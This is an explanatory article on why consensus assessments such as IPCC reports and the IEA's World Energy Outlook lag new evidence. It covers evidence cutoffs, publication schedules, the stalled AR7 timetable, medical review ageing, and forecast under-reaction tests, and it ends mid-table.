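# How expert consensus assessments lag new evidence and revise their projections

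## What a consensus assessment is and what it means for one to lag

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel of experts agrees on a joint account of the evidence on a question, usually for policymakers. Governments ask for them because no minister can read all the research on climate, energy or artificial intelligence, and because a single adviser may be mistaken or partisan. Most belong to a series, in which the same body returns to the same question every year or every few years. Each report in the series is an edition, and a revision is the change in an estimate of the same quantity from one edition to the next.

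Critics often complain that these reports lag the science. The complaint can mean at least four different things, each with its own evidence and remedy.

### Three ways to pool expert judgement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up by the United Nations in 1988, is the standard example of a negotiated assessment. It has produced six full assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's process and proposes that a large AI research conference do something similar. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors from them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors work in three groups and settle findings by reasoned agreement, without a vote. Where they cannot agree, they use standard wording for uncertainty or present the rival interpretations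 side by side. Outside experts review each report over several rounds.

An institutional outlook comes from the staff of one organisation. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based intergovernmental body with more than 30 member countries, publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2026 edition, according to Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock*, runs to more than 560 pages and uses government and private data to describe several possible futures. It is a consensus in the weaker sense that governments and companies use one organisation's view as a common reference. The agency can publish an edition every year because its analysts do not have to negotiate each number with a panel of outside authors.

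The organisers of an expert survey or forecasting panel put the same questions to many people separately and publish the spread of answers, usually with the median. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia does this every quarter in its Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States. Respondents do not have to agree with each other or endorse the median, so a survey is not strictly a consensus assessment, but researchers can study changes in its medians from round to round in the same way as a consensus panel's revisions.

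The boundaries are not sharp. Bommasani separates evidence synthesis, gathering and sorting research findings, from consensus formation, getting experts to agree on what those findings show. He classes the International AI Safety Report as synthesis, but it still counts as a consensus assessment by the definition above because 96 experts contributed to a single joint account.

### Forecasts, projections and ranges

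A forecast is a statement of what its maker expects to happen, with or without a probability. A projection is a statement of what would happen under stated assumptions, for example about economies and technology, which according to the IPCC glossary may or may not come true. A scenario is the set of assumptions from which modellers calculate a projection, and it often has no assigned probability.

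The distinction between a projection and a forecast is hard to maintain. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, says in its glossary entry *prediction* that a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it the most likely one. The *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). Yet its Stated Policies Scenario, as Carbon Brief explains in its article *IEA*, includes policies that governments only intend to bring forward and that the agency judges likely to go ahead. That judgement brings the scenario closer to a forecast, and readers then treat it as one. Daily Sabah's reporter, for example, wrote that the agency "forecasts" a steep fall in oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

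The figures from the 2026 edition, reported in Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), show how much the projections depend on their assumptions. Electricity made up 23% of the world's final energy consumption in 2025. By 2035 its share reaches 28% in the Current Policies Scenario (which counts only policies that governments had implemented by August 2026), 29% in the Stated Policies Scenario, and 35% in a scenario that maps a route to net zero emissions by 2050. An actual share of 31% in 2035 would not by itself refute any of the three scenarios.

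A central estimate is a panel's single best guess, usually the median, with half of the probability on either side. The panel also gives a range around it. In IPCC usage, a "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. "Likely" comes from a fixed scale, which *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out as follows.

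| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

They also let authors use three terms from the previous assessment: extremely likely (95–100%), more likely than not (above 50%) and extremely unlikely (0–5%). The boundaries are "fuzzy", and the categories nest, so a finding with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that confidence is not a probability.

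A likely range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it, though readers can easily mistake its ends for outer limits. If it leaves out a full third, split evenly between the two ends, there is about a one-in-six chance that the true value lies above the range.

The tail of a probability distribution is the far end, where outcomes are improbable but often severe. The IPCC also uses the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which includes events whose probability is not well known. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report on tails because risk depends on consequence as well as probability. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of losing 40 give the same expected loss of 20 lives, but a panel that reports only the middle of the distribution would leave out the first.

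### Four ways of being behind the evidence

Suppose that every five years a panel estimates how far a lake will have risen by 2060. The lake and its numbers are invented.

A panel's report may be out of date. Every panel has an evidence cutoff, the date after which it adds no new findings to the report. Suppose the studies available at three successive cutoffs support a rise of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres, and the panel correctly publishes those figures. Someone who reads the middle edition four years after its cutoff will still find 40, when the latest studies already support 48. This gap comes entirely from the time since the cutoff, and the next edition closes it.

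Under-reaction is a different fault: the panel has the new evidence in hand and moves its estimate by less than that evidence warrants. Let the studies jump from 40 to 60 just before the second edition and then stay there. A panel attached to its old number might publish 40, 48, 53 and 56. Each time it closes two-fifths of the remaining gap, by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (evidence − old estimate), with *k* = 0.4.

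A panel with *k* = 1 would have gone to 60 at once. The revisions (+8, +5, +3) all point in one direction, which suggests under-reaction, because an outsider who knew the history could have predicted the direction of the next one. But such a run isn't proof, since real evidence may also keep pointing the same way, and distinguishing the two cases requires statistical tests. The IPCC has long known of the danger of under-reaction. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors that estimates can stay anchored on earlier values more than is justified.

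Now suppose the evidence at four editions supports 40, 50, 45 and 60 centimetres, while the panel publishes 34, 44, 39 and 54. This is constant bias, because every estimate is six centimetres too low. The revisions (+10, −5, +15) match the movements of the evidence exactly, so studying them alone would not reveal the bias. Detecting it requires the outcomes or an independent reading of the same studies. Brysse and colleagues (2012) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate science is biased towards less alarming estimates, and call this "erring on the side of least drama". They grant that IPCC assessments have also over-predicted, though less often. Their claim is about the direction of the errors and, unlike in the lake example, the errors need not be equal in size.

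Finally, a panel can do everything right and still be wrong. Suppose it gives each of six lakes a likely range of 10 centimetres on either side of the central estimate, and the outcomes differ from the central estimates by +16, −9, +4, −12, +7 and −6. The errors average zero, and two of the six outcomes fall outside their ranges, which is the number to expect if each range had a two-thirds chance of holding the true value. If a panel's likely ranges never failed over a long series, they would be too wide. One bad miss is therefore weak evidence of a flawed assessment. Six misses on the same side would be stronger evidence, but only if the lakes are independent. If all six estimates relied on the same mistaken assumption about rainfall, the misses would be closer to a single piece of evidence.

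A report can combine these faults. For example, an edition may be three years old and also too cautious. Distinguishing the faults matters because they need different remedies. Publishing every year would keep a report current but would not correct a constant bias.

### Why old projections are hard to score

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened, although the IPCC glossary notes that no single measure can sum up all aspects of a prediction's quality. A projection is harder to score because its assumptions may not have come true.

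Suppose a water company projects in 2010 how much water its town will use each day in 2020. It assumes 600,000 inhabitants using 200 litres a day each, or 120 million litres in total. In 2020 the town uses 95 million, so the projection is 26% too high. But the town has only 500,000 inhabitants. With the correct population, the company's method gives 100 million litres, which is 5% too high. Most of the error came from the population figure, which the company's engineers had probably taken from someone else.

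Correcting for population can also reveal an error. If those 500,000 people had used 240 litres each, demand would have been exactly 120 million litres, matching the projection. But the estimate of use per person would have been 17% too low, and an unrelated error in the projected population would have hidden this.

The fair way to judge a projection is to assess its method and its assumptions separately. This works well when the assumptions cover matters outside the assessment's subject, but less well when they include what readers want to know. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* describes the Current Policies Scenario as offering a "generally cautious perspective" on how fast new energy technologies can spread. A reader who wants to know how fast solar power will grow learns little from being told, ten years later, that the projection was sound except for its assumption about solar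 growth.

The baseline can also change between editions. Scientists commonly measure global warming against the average of 1850–1900, but the IPCC glossary allows for more recent baselines. If the world warmed by 0.7°C between an old baseline and a new one, then 2.0°C of warming relative to the old baseline is 1.3°C relative to the new one, and a careless reader could mistake the difference for a large downward revision. The IPCC also defines warming as an average over a period long enough to smooth out single years, for example 20 or 30 years. If that period is 20 years centred on 2020, nobody can make a final check of a projection for 2020 until about 2030.

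The scenarios behind projections change between assessments. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment used four emission pathways, and modellers had developed a new set by the Sixth, so a difference in projected temperature between the two may come from the inputs. The IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario with the 2020 edition of the *World Energy Outlook* and brought it back in 2025, leaving a gap of several years in the series. A scenario's contents can also change while its name stays the same. Carbon Brief reported that projected warming by 2100 under the Stated Policies Scenario rose from 2.4°C in the 2024 edition to 2.5°C in the 2025 edition. Since that scenario follows what governments say they will do, some or all of such a change may reflect new government plans rather than an earlier misreading of the evidence by the agency's analysts.

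The terms that assessments use to express uncertainty have also changed. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defined "likely" as a probability of 66 to 90% and "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Three years after that assessment, Mastrandrea and colleagues extended the range for "likely" to 100% and stopped defining confidence as a probability. A "high confidence" statement from before the change therefore has a different meaning from one made after it.

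### What consensus is for

One competent reviewer could post an update every month, faster than a negotiated assessment, but the update would lack two qualities that Bommasani names, legitimacy and credibility. A process is legitimate when the participants have the expertise and other scientists can easily take part. Its result is credible when outsiders can see that the agreement rests on evidence rather than pressure. Both qualities matter most when the parties to a decision distrust each other. Bommasani links the IPCC's reports closely to international climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. States with opposed interests can bargain more easily when they don't also have to argue about which scientists to believe.

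Checking takes time as well, and sometimes the delay prevents a mistake. Suppose that a new study puts the rise of the invented lake at 70 centimetres when all the other evidence points to 40, and that two years later another team traces the result to a faulty gauge. A panel that had raised its projection only to 42 would have been right to be cautious, even if it had looked slow. But if the gauge had been sound, the same caution would have left the towns on the shore with walls that were too low. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe this choice in statistical terms, explaining that authors can frame findings to avoid either false alarms or missed ones, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise.

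How much delay a panel can tolerate depends on how fast its subject changes. If the best estimate for the lake rises by two centimetres a year, a report four years past its cutoff is eight centimetres too low, which a sensible safety margin would cover. But if a quantity doubles every year, a four-year-old figure is too small by a factor of sixteen.

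## How the writing and approval schedule ages the evidence

The IPCC published its most recent full report on the physical science of climate change on 9 August 2021. The report could use only studies that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year, so its newest evidence was already six months old. Governments will have to rely on it until its successor comes out, in April 2028 at the earliest. The evidence will therefore age more than ten times as long while the report is in use as it did while the report was in production.

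### From outline to publication

Working Group I, the IPCC's physical science group, wrote the report as the first part of the Sixth Assessment. Governments elected the leadership for that cycle in 2015. Experts then planned the contents, a stage called scoping, and governments approved the outline in 2017. According to lecture slides by Plattner, authors were nominated that same year and selected in 2018. In October 2017, while the call for authors was still open, Future Earth's *Report on IPCC plenary and the sixth assessment cycle* (2017) gave April 2021 as the planned publication date.

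The authors first met in June 2018. They wrote an internal draft for colleagues to comment on, then three drafts for outsiders. Experts comment on the first outside draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the third, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Government delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

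The pandemic disrupted the IPCC's (2018) schedule. The later dates below come from the IPCC's revised timetable (2020), its *Changes to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Strategic Planning Schedule* (2021) and its *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021).

| Stage | Plan of July 2018 | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of first draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 | unchanged |
| Expert and government review of second draft | 2 March–26 April 2020 | 2 March–5 June 2020 |
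| Last day for journals to accept a study | 30 September 2020 | 31 January 2021 |
| Final draft of chapters due | 18 October 2020 | 12 March 2021 |
| Government review of final draft | 7 December 2020–31 January 2021 | 3 May–20 June 2021 |
| Line-by-line approval | 12–16 April 2021 | 26 July–6 August 2021 |
| Publication | April 2021 | 9 August 2021 |

The 2018 plan also set an earlier deadline, 31 December 2019, for researchers to submit their papers to a journal. The authors evidently did not enforce it strictly, because the finished report discusses how the 2020 lockdowns affected emissions and air quality. The deadline for acceptance was the binding one. IPCC Working Group II's newsletter *IPCC update 12 the wheels of SR Cities is in motion* explains that the cutoff gives authors enough time to evaluate everything they cite.

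The two original deadlines were nine months apart, which suggests roughly how long the IPCC expected journals to take. Under that plan, a team that submitted its paper on the last day of 2019 would have waited more than 15 months to see it in an IPCC report. Because the measurements behind a paper are older still, the evidence cutoff understates the age of the findings.

A new study became less likely to change the report well before the cutoff. Outside experts could formally comment until 5 June 2020. Authors could still add papers that journals accepted over the next eight months, but only governments would review how the authors had interpreted them. If a paper was accepted at the end of January, the authors had six weeks to work it into the final chapters, which was enough time to add a paragraph but probably not to rethink a chapter's main conclusion.

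Line-by-line approval and the wait for the press conference account for only 14 of the 190 days between cutoff and publication. The approval session took about 300 delegates eleven days, more than twice as long as originally planned, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible*. Going by the scheduled dates, the authors spent the first 40 days on the final chapters, then another 52 working with the support staff on the summary and the package for governments. Governments had 48 days to comment, and the session opened 36 days after that. Delegates bargained over the wording of findings that the authors had settled months before, so a shorter session would have made the evidence only a few days fresher.

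Because of the pandemic, the IPCC postponed the cutoff for the physical science report by four months and the approval session by three and a half. This let in studies that the original schedule would have excluded, and the evidence was no older at publication than originally planned. The IPCC did not finish the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings, until March 2023, more than two years after the physical science cutoff.

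### The timetable of the Seventh Assessment

The next cycle began in July 2023. IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change* dates the scoping meeting to December 2024, the approval of the outlines to February 2025 and the choice of authors to July 2025. Experts reviewed the first draft of the physical science report from 10 August to 2 October 2026, the dates announced by the IPCC (2026). Governments have not yet agreed when to publish any of the three main reports.

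Governments usually approve the timetable for an IPCC assessment in "a matter of minutes", Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). For the seventh assessment (AR7), they failed to agree at six sessions in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They resumed talks online in December, agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Vautard called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

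The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four scheduling options left after the Addis Ababa meeting. All four place the physical science report in April or May 2028. The reports on impacts and on cutting emissions would follow between July and October 2028 on the fastest schedules, and in April and July 2029 on the slowest. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so by his estimate that is no longer possible.

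India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Russia want more time. They argue mainly that a fast process favours rich countries, whose scientists publish sooner and can more easily take unpaid leave to write for the IPCC. Some opponents suspect oil producers of stalling, which Russia's economy ministry calls a "deliberate misrepresentation". The dates only partly support the demand for more time. On the faster schedules, the impacts report would have about 21 months from the start of expert review to publication, much the same as the physical science report, whose date Saudi Arabia accepts. But Saudi Arabia also objects to overlapping reviews and crowded approval sessions. A small ministry would struggle to comment on three reports at once, even if the time allowed for each were enough on its own.

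Delaying a report does not make its evidence older at publication, provided that the cutoff is delayed too. A later cutoff also admits more research, including work from institutions that are slow to publish. In the meantime, though, people must keep using the old edition. Without new reports, negotiators at the stocktake would have to use those of 2021 and 2022. If the physical science report appears in May 2028, its predecessor's cutoff will by then be seven years and three months old.

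Skea said in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* that if a paper misses one cutoff, authors can consider it in a later assessment. A 2014 article now on the business news site Trellis, *9 recent scientific findings on climate change*, lists results that came too late for the Fifth Assessment, which had cutoffs in 2013. They include evidence that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet had begun an irreversible collapse. The next full report on the physical science came out in 2021. Special reports can fill some of the gap, and the IPCC issued three in the last cycle, including one on the ocean and ice. It plans only one in this cycle, on cities, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo para su Séptimo* (2026).

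### How fast a figure goes out of date

A simple model shows when such waits matter. Let *L* be the number of months from the cutoff to publication, and *T* the number from publication to the next edition. Suppose the report gives the correct value, as of the cutoff, of a quantity that doubles every *d* months. Then

true value on publication day = 2^(*L*/*d*) × reported value

true value just before replacement = 2^((*L* + *T*)/*d*) × reported value

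The table is for a hypothetical panel that works much faster than the IPCC, publishing two months after its cutoff and issuing a new edition every year (*L* = 2, *T* = 12). It gives the number by which a reader would have to multiply the published figure to get the true one.

| Doubling time | On publication day | Six months later | Just before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
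| 4 months | 1.4 | 4.0 | 11.3 |

By the end of the year, readers are wrong by a factor of 4 or 11. Publishing more often would reduce this error more than producing each report faster. With a doubling time of four months, a panel that published on the day of its cutoff would still be out by a factor of 8 a year later. If it kept its two months of production but published every six months, the factor would never go above 4.

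Readers can correct for the age of the evidence if the report gives the cutoff date and the growth rate as well as the level. This correction works only while the growth rate holds. Suppose the panel reports a doubling time of seven months, but growth speeds up right after the cutoff and the quantity starts doubling every four months. Fourteen months after the cutoff, a reader using the reported rate would multiply the old figure by 4 and get an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.8.

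With the IPCC's six months of production and 81 months between editions, a figure that doubles every seven months would be too small by a factor of more than 5,000 by the time the next report came out. But the IPCC mostly deals with things that change slowly. Working Group I put the rise in sea level at 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018. At that rate, the sea rises 2.7 centimetres in the seven and a quarter years from one report's cutoff to the next report's publication, which is little enough for a harbour engineer to tolerate. The total rise between 1901 and 2018 was 20 centimetres.

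However, the model covers only changes in the thing measured, and a projection can also go out of date because scientists come to understand that thing better. For example, the studies of ice-sheet flow that missed the deadline for the Fourth Assessment mattered because they cast doubt on the models used to project sea level in 2100, regardless of how much the sea had risen in the meantime. Nobody can assign a doubling time to that kind of change, but medical researchers have measured how often it happens.

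### Lags that medical researchers have measured

When many trials have tested the same treatment, researchers can pool them in order of date, adding one at a time, to find the year the combined result became clear. Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) did this for heart-attack treatments in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations of clinical experts*. They then compared the pooled results with the advice experts were giving at the time in textbook chapters and review articles.

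The longest delay found was for clot-dissolving drugs. By 1973, ten trials with about 2,500 patients in total had shown that the drugs reduced deaths, and chance was an unlikely explanation. Most textbooks and reviews did not recommend the drugs for routine use until about 13 years later. Researchers kept testing them, and by 1990 there had been 70 trials with more than 48,000 patients. Experts were also slow to drop treatments. Many still recommended lidocaine as a routine precaution against dangerous heart rhythms, although the pooled trials showed no reduction in deaths.

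Publishing schedules can explain only a small part of those 13 years, because new textbooks and reviews were coming out the whole time. Antman and colleagues thought the job had become too big for individual experts, who lacked the databases and statistical methods to find and combine all the trials. The delay also looks worse in hindsight than it was. The early trials were small and varied, and the drugs can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor in 1973 had some reason to wait for a large trial. The first very large one, an Italian study of almost 12,000 patients, was published in 1986, and the advice changed soon afterwards.

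In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues studied a question closer to the one about IPCC reports. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the research on a question, then combine the results. Shojania and colleagues checked 100 such reviews, published between 1995 and 2005, for later evidence that would have called for an update. They counted a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in effect size, or other important findings, such as a newly discovered harm or a better treatment.

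They found such evidence for 57 of the 100 reviews. Half of the reviews were out of date within 5.5 years of publication, 23% within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the new evidence already existed on the day of publication. Reviews of heart and circulatory treatments went out of date faster than the rest.

Their results also show how much reviews age during production. Only 4% of the reviews needed an update within a year of the end of their literature search, but 15% needed one within a year of publication, because some time had already passed since the search.

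A newer measurement suggests that production remains slow. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews of medical interventions using data from the PROSPERO registry*, followed 195 reviews whose authors had registered their plans in advance. The reviews took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, and the slowest took 186. Authors often register before they search, so for most reviews this interval is an upper bound on the lag between search and publication.

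Nobody seems to have measured how quickly findings in climate science go out of date, as Shojania and colleagues did for medical reviews. If climate findings aged at the same rate, about half would need an update before a seven-year IPCC cycle ended. The comparison is loose because a medical review usually answers one narrow question, which a single large trial can reopen, while many IPCC findings rest on several independent lines of evidence and should last longer.

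### What the delay buys

Working Group I had 234 authors for the Sixth Assessment. They assessed 14,000 papers and dealt with 78,000 review comments, according to *IPCC 1 pager*, a short text on the limits of reviewing research by hand. The task is growing. The whole Fifth Assessment drew on about 30,000 publications, and the whole Sixth on more than 66,000. Reading so many papers and answering so many comments takes up some of the months between cutoff and publication.

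Review on this scale catches many mistakes but not all, and the time it takes is of little use if authors don't act on reviewers' comments. The Fourth Assessment's 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, and the error helped prompt the outside inquiry into its procedures that year.

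Caution was right in the invented example of the lake's faulty gauge, and it was also right in a real case. *Quantification of ocean heat uptake from changes in atmospheric O2 and CO2 composition*, published by Resplandy, Keeling and colleagues at the end of October 2018, gave a new estimate of how much heat the oceans had absorbed. News reports described it as 60% above the IPCC's earlier figure. Within about a week, Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, found errors in the treatment of uncertainty. Correcting them changed the central estimate little but increased the uncertainty roughly fourfold, which removed most of the case for revising the older figure. Resplandy and colleagues retracted the paper in September 2019.

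*Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 famous medical studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of them and found a weaker effect for another seven, almost a third in total. A panel that accepted every prominent new result at face value would often have to revise its conclusions.

But a six-month wait is too short to avoid most of these reversals. One of the contradicted studies, from 1991, linked hormone treatment after menopause to less heart disease, and the large trial that settled the question did not report its results until 2002. The IPCC's schedule gives many people time to read a paper closely enough to find a flaw in a calculation, but not to repeat the research. Even in a two-month production period, a panel could have heard of Lewis's objections to the ocean study,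 though not of its retraction.

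## Why groups of experts revise in steps that are too small

Experts can revise too little even when they have the evidence. The panel in the lake example closed only two-fifths of the gap with each edition, and slow publishing was not the main cause of the 13-year delay over clot-dissolving drugs. Economists have studied this habit for forty years. Professional forecasters of growth and inflation are convenient to study because they publish new numbers every month or quarter and the outcomes soon follow. The research has produced a test for under-reaction and an explanation of how it can happen even if no individual expert is stubborn.

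### Predicting the next revision from the last one

If a forecaster knows on Monday that she will raise her inflation forecast on Friday, she already has a reason to raise it on Monday. A forecaster who uses all the evidence she has may still revise often, but nobody can predict the direction of her revisions.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. An outsider cannot list everything a forecaster knew, so Nordhaus tested a weaker condition. Forecasters certainly know their own past forecasts, so their past revisions should be of no help in predicting the next one. The test needs a series of forecasts of the same event, for example next year's growth as forecast each quarter. The researcher calculates the revisions and fits the line

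this revision = *a* + *b* × last revision + surprise

If the forecasts are efficient, *b* is zero. If *b* is positive, an upward revision tends to be followed by another, which is a sign of under-reaction. With *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 0, a forecaster who has just added one point will on average add half a point next time, then a quarter, and so on. These later revisions add up to one more point, so someone who knew the pattern could have added two points at the start. A negative *b* means forecasters overshoot and then reverse part of the change.

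Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. The same shocks must have affected some of the forecasts, so these are fewer than 51 independent results, but chance is still a very poor explanation. Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, rapid changes. Forecasters may prefer small steps because jumping from 2% to 5% in a month draws attention to how wrong the 2% was, while three steps of one point look like careful tracking.

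Researchers can run this test without knowing the outcome. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) chose it for that reason in *Information Rigidities*, because statistical offices keep correcting their growth figures long after first publication, and a test that used outcomes would require choosing which version of the figures to use. The advantage is even greater for estimates of sea level in 2100, since the outcome won't be known for decades.

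But the test is meant for forecasts, and a projection can fail it even if the analysts have read all the evidence correctly. If governments keep adding climate policies, for example, anyone can predict that the emissions in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario will fall from edition to edition.

### Predicting the error from the revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used a related test that brings in the outcome:

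outcome − new forecast = *a* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast) + surprise

The left side is the error that remains after the revision. If *β* is positive, outcomes tend to be above the new forecast after forecasters raise it and below it after they lower it, which means that revisions tend to be in the right direction but too small.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a *β* of 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation, measured by the price index for the whole economy. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation turned out on average 1.2 points higher than the new forecast. Across 13 economic variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they found an average *β* of about 0.7. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues report both figures in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). They repeated the inflation test with data up to 2016 and got 1.4.

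### Two ways to get a positive coefficient

Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that *β* can be positive even if every forecaster is rational, as long as they do not all have the same up-to-date information. There are two standard accounts of how this happens.

In the first, which economists call sticky information, people update only now and then because it takes time and money to keep up. Suppose ten experts all expect the lake to rise by 40 centimetres when new studies move the evidence to 60. Four of them read the studies and go to 60. The other six are busy and stay at 40. The average goes to 48, a revision of 8, and the remaining gap is 12. The gap is 1.5 times the revision, so *β* is 1.5. More generally, if a share *k* of the experts update in each round, the average follows the same rule as the slow panel's estimate. The revision is *k* times the old gap, and what remains is (1 − *k*)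 times the old gap. Dividing the second by the first gives

*β* = (1 − *k*) / *k*

The outcome will usually differ from what the evidence supported, but an unpredictable difference does not affect the coefficient on average. In the next round, another four of the ten experts, chosen at random, update, and the average closes two-fifths of the remaining gap. Each revision is therefore (1 − *k*) times the last, apart from the effect of fresh news, so Nordhaus's *b* equals 1 − *k*.

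In the second account, noisy information, all ten experts update every time, but each has only a private, imperfect reading of the lake. Each expert therefore moves only a fraction *k* of the way from her old forecast to her new reading. Some readings are too high and others too low, so in a large group the errors cancel out. The average forecast then follows the same rule as before, with the same formulas for *β* and *b*, but *k* is now the weight each expert gives to new information.

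| Share of the gap closed each round (*k*) | Nordhaus's *b* | Coibion and Gorodnichenko's *β* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

A *β* of 1.2 corresponds to a *k* of 0.45. If information is sticky, fewer than half of inflation forecasters update in a given quarter, and the typical one updates every six or seven months. If it is noisy, they all update but give new information slightly less weight than their old forecast. Either way, the average forecast closes about 91% of a gap within four quarters. A panel that closed 45% of the gap per edition and published every seven years would need 28 years to do the same. Experts keep reading between editions, so 28 years is surely too long, but small revisions cause longer delays when editions are further apart.

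The sticky and noisy information accounts predict the same behaviour for the average, so only data on individuals can separate them. Dovern and colleagues studied 188,639 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, made between 1989 and 2010, mostly by banks and research institutes. In any three months, 80 to 90% of the forecasters revised theirs at least once. Under the sticky account, the *b* of about 0.5 for revisions of the average forecast would mean that only about half of them did. So most forecasters were paying attention, which favours noisy information as the main explanation, at least for people whose job is to publish forecasts. Authors who assess climate research in time left over from other work may be more like the six busy experts.

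### How averaging dilutes the evidence

Under the noisy account, a group of experts' average will move too little even when each expert makes the best possible use of what they know.

Suppose four experts start with the same estimate, or prior, that a lake will rise by 40 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. Each then takes an independent reading whose error also has a standard deviation of 10. Because the reading is as reliable as the prior, each expert should move halfway towards it. The readings are 48, 56, 64 and 72, so the forecasts become 44, 48, 52 and 56. The average reading is 60, but the average forecast rises only from 40 to 50.

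Someone who saw all four readings would have five equally reliable pieces of information, the prior and the readings, with a mean of 56. With 25 experts and the same average reading of 60, the mean would be 59.2, and with 99 experts it would be 59.8. In general, *n* readings justify moving *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way from the prior to the average reading. But if each expert moves halfway from the prior to their own reading, the average estimate also moves only halfway, however many experts there are.

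The average forecast moves too little because it counts the prior too often. The prior carries no more information than a single reading, but it makes up half of every forecast and therefore half of the average. Some forecasting researchers correct for this by moving the average further from the prior, which is called extremizing.

The same setup produces repeated revisions in the same direction. Suppose the experts keep their readings to themselves and each takes a second and a third, again averaging 60 across a large group. The average forecast, which rose from 40 to 50 after the first reading, then rises to 53.3 and 55. The three revisions are +10, +3.3 and +1.7. An outsider who knew how the group worked could have predicted the direction of the last two, even though no expert made a mistake.

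A good objection is that experts could correct this lag once the group publishes its average. If the average is 50 and they know that everyone moved halfway from 40, they can work out that the readings averaged 60, and should move almost all the way there in the next round. Economic forecasters do see one another's numbers. In the survey that Dovern and colleagues used, panellists had probably seen each competitor's forecast from the month before. The lag can still persist because fresh private news keeps arriving, or because people don't make this inference in full. The inference is hard in practice, since nobody knows how much weight the others gave to their own readings.

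The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent. If all 25 experts have read the same study, they have only one reading in total, and 50 is the right answer. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as a model they all use, the pooled evidence supports only about 53.

Averaging is therefore probably a bigger problem for surveys than for negotiated assessments. Survey respondents answer separately, and each may know something the others don't. IPCC authors assess the same published papers and discuss them for years, so they can pool their evidence before settling on a number. This works only if they exchange the evidence itself. If panel members share only their estimates and then compromise, they are averaging just as a survey does.

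### Individuals often over-react

If noisy information were the whole explanation, an individual forecaster's errors would be unrelated to her own revisions, because a rational forecaster gives her own information its proper weight. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 financial institutions.

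For the average forecast, *β* was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and clearly distinguishable from zero (at the 5% level) in nine. For individual forecasters, pooled together, it was negative in 14 of the 22, clearly so in eight. Individuals who raised their forecasts had usually raised them too far. Six of the series show the range:

| Quantity forecast | *β* for the average | *β* for individuals |
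|---|---|---|
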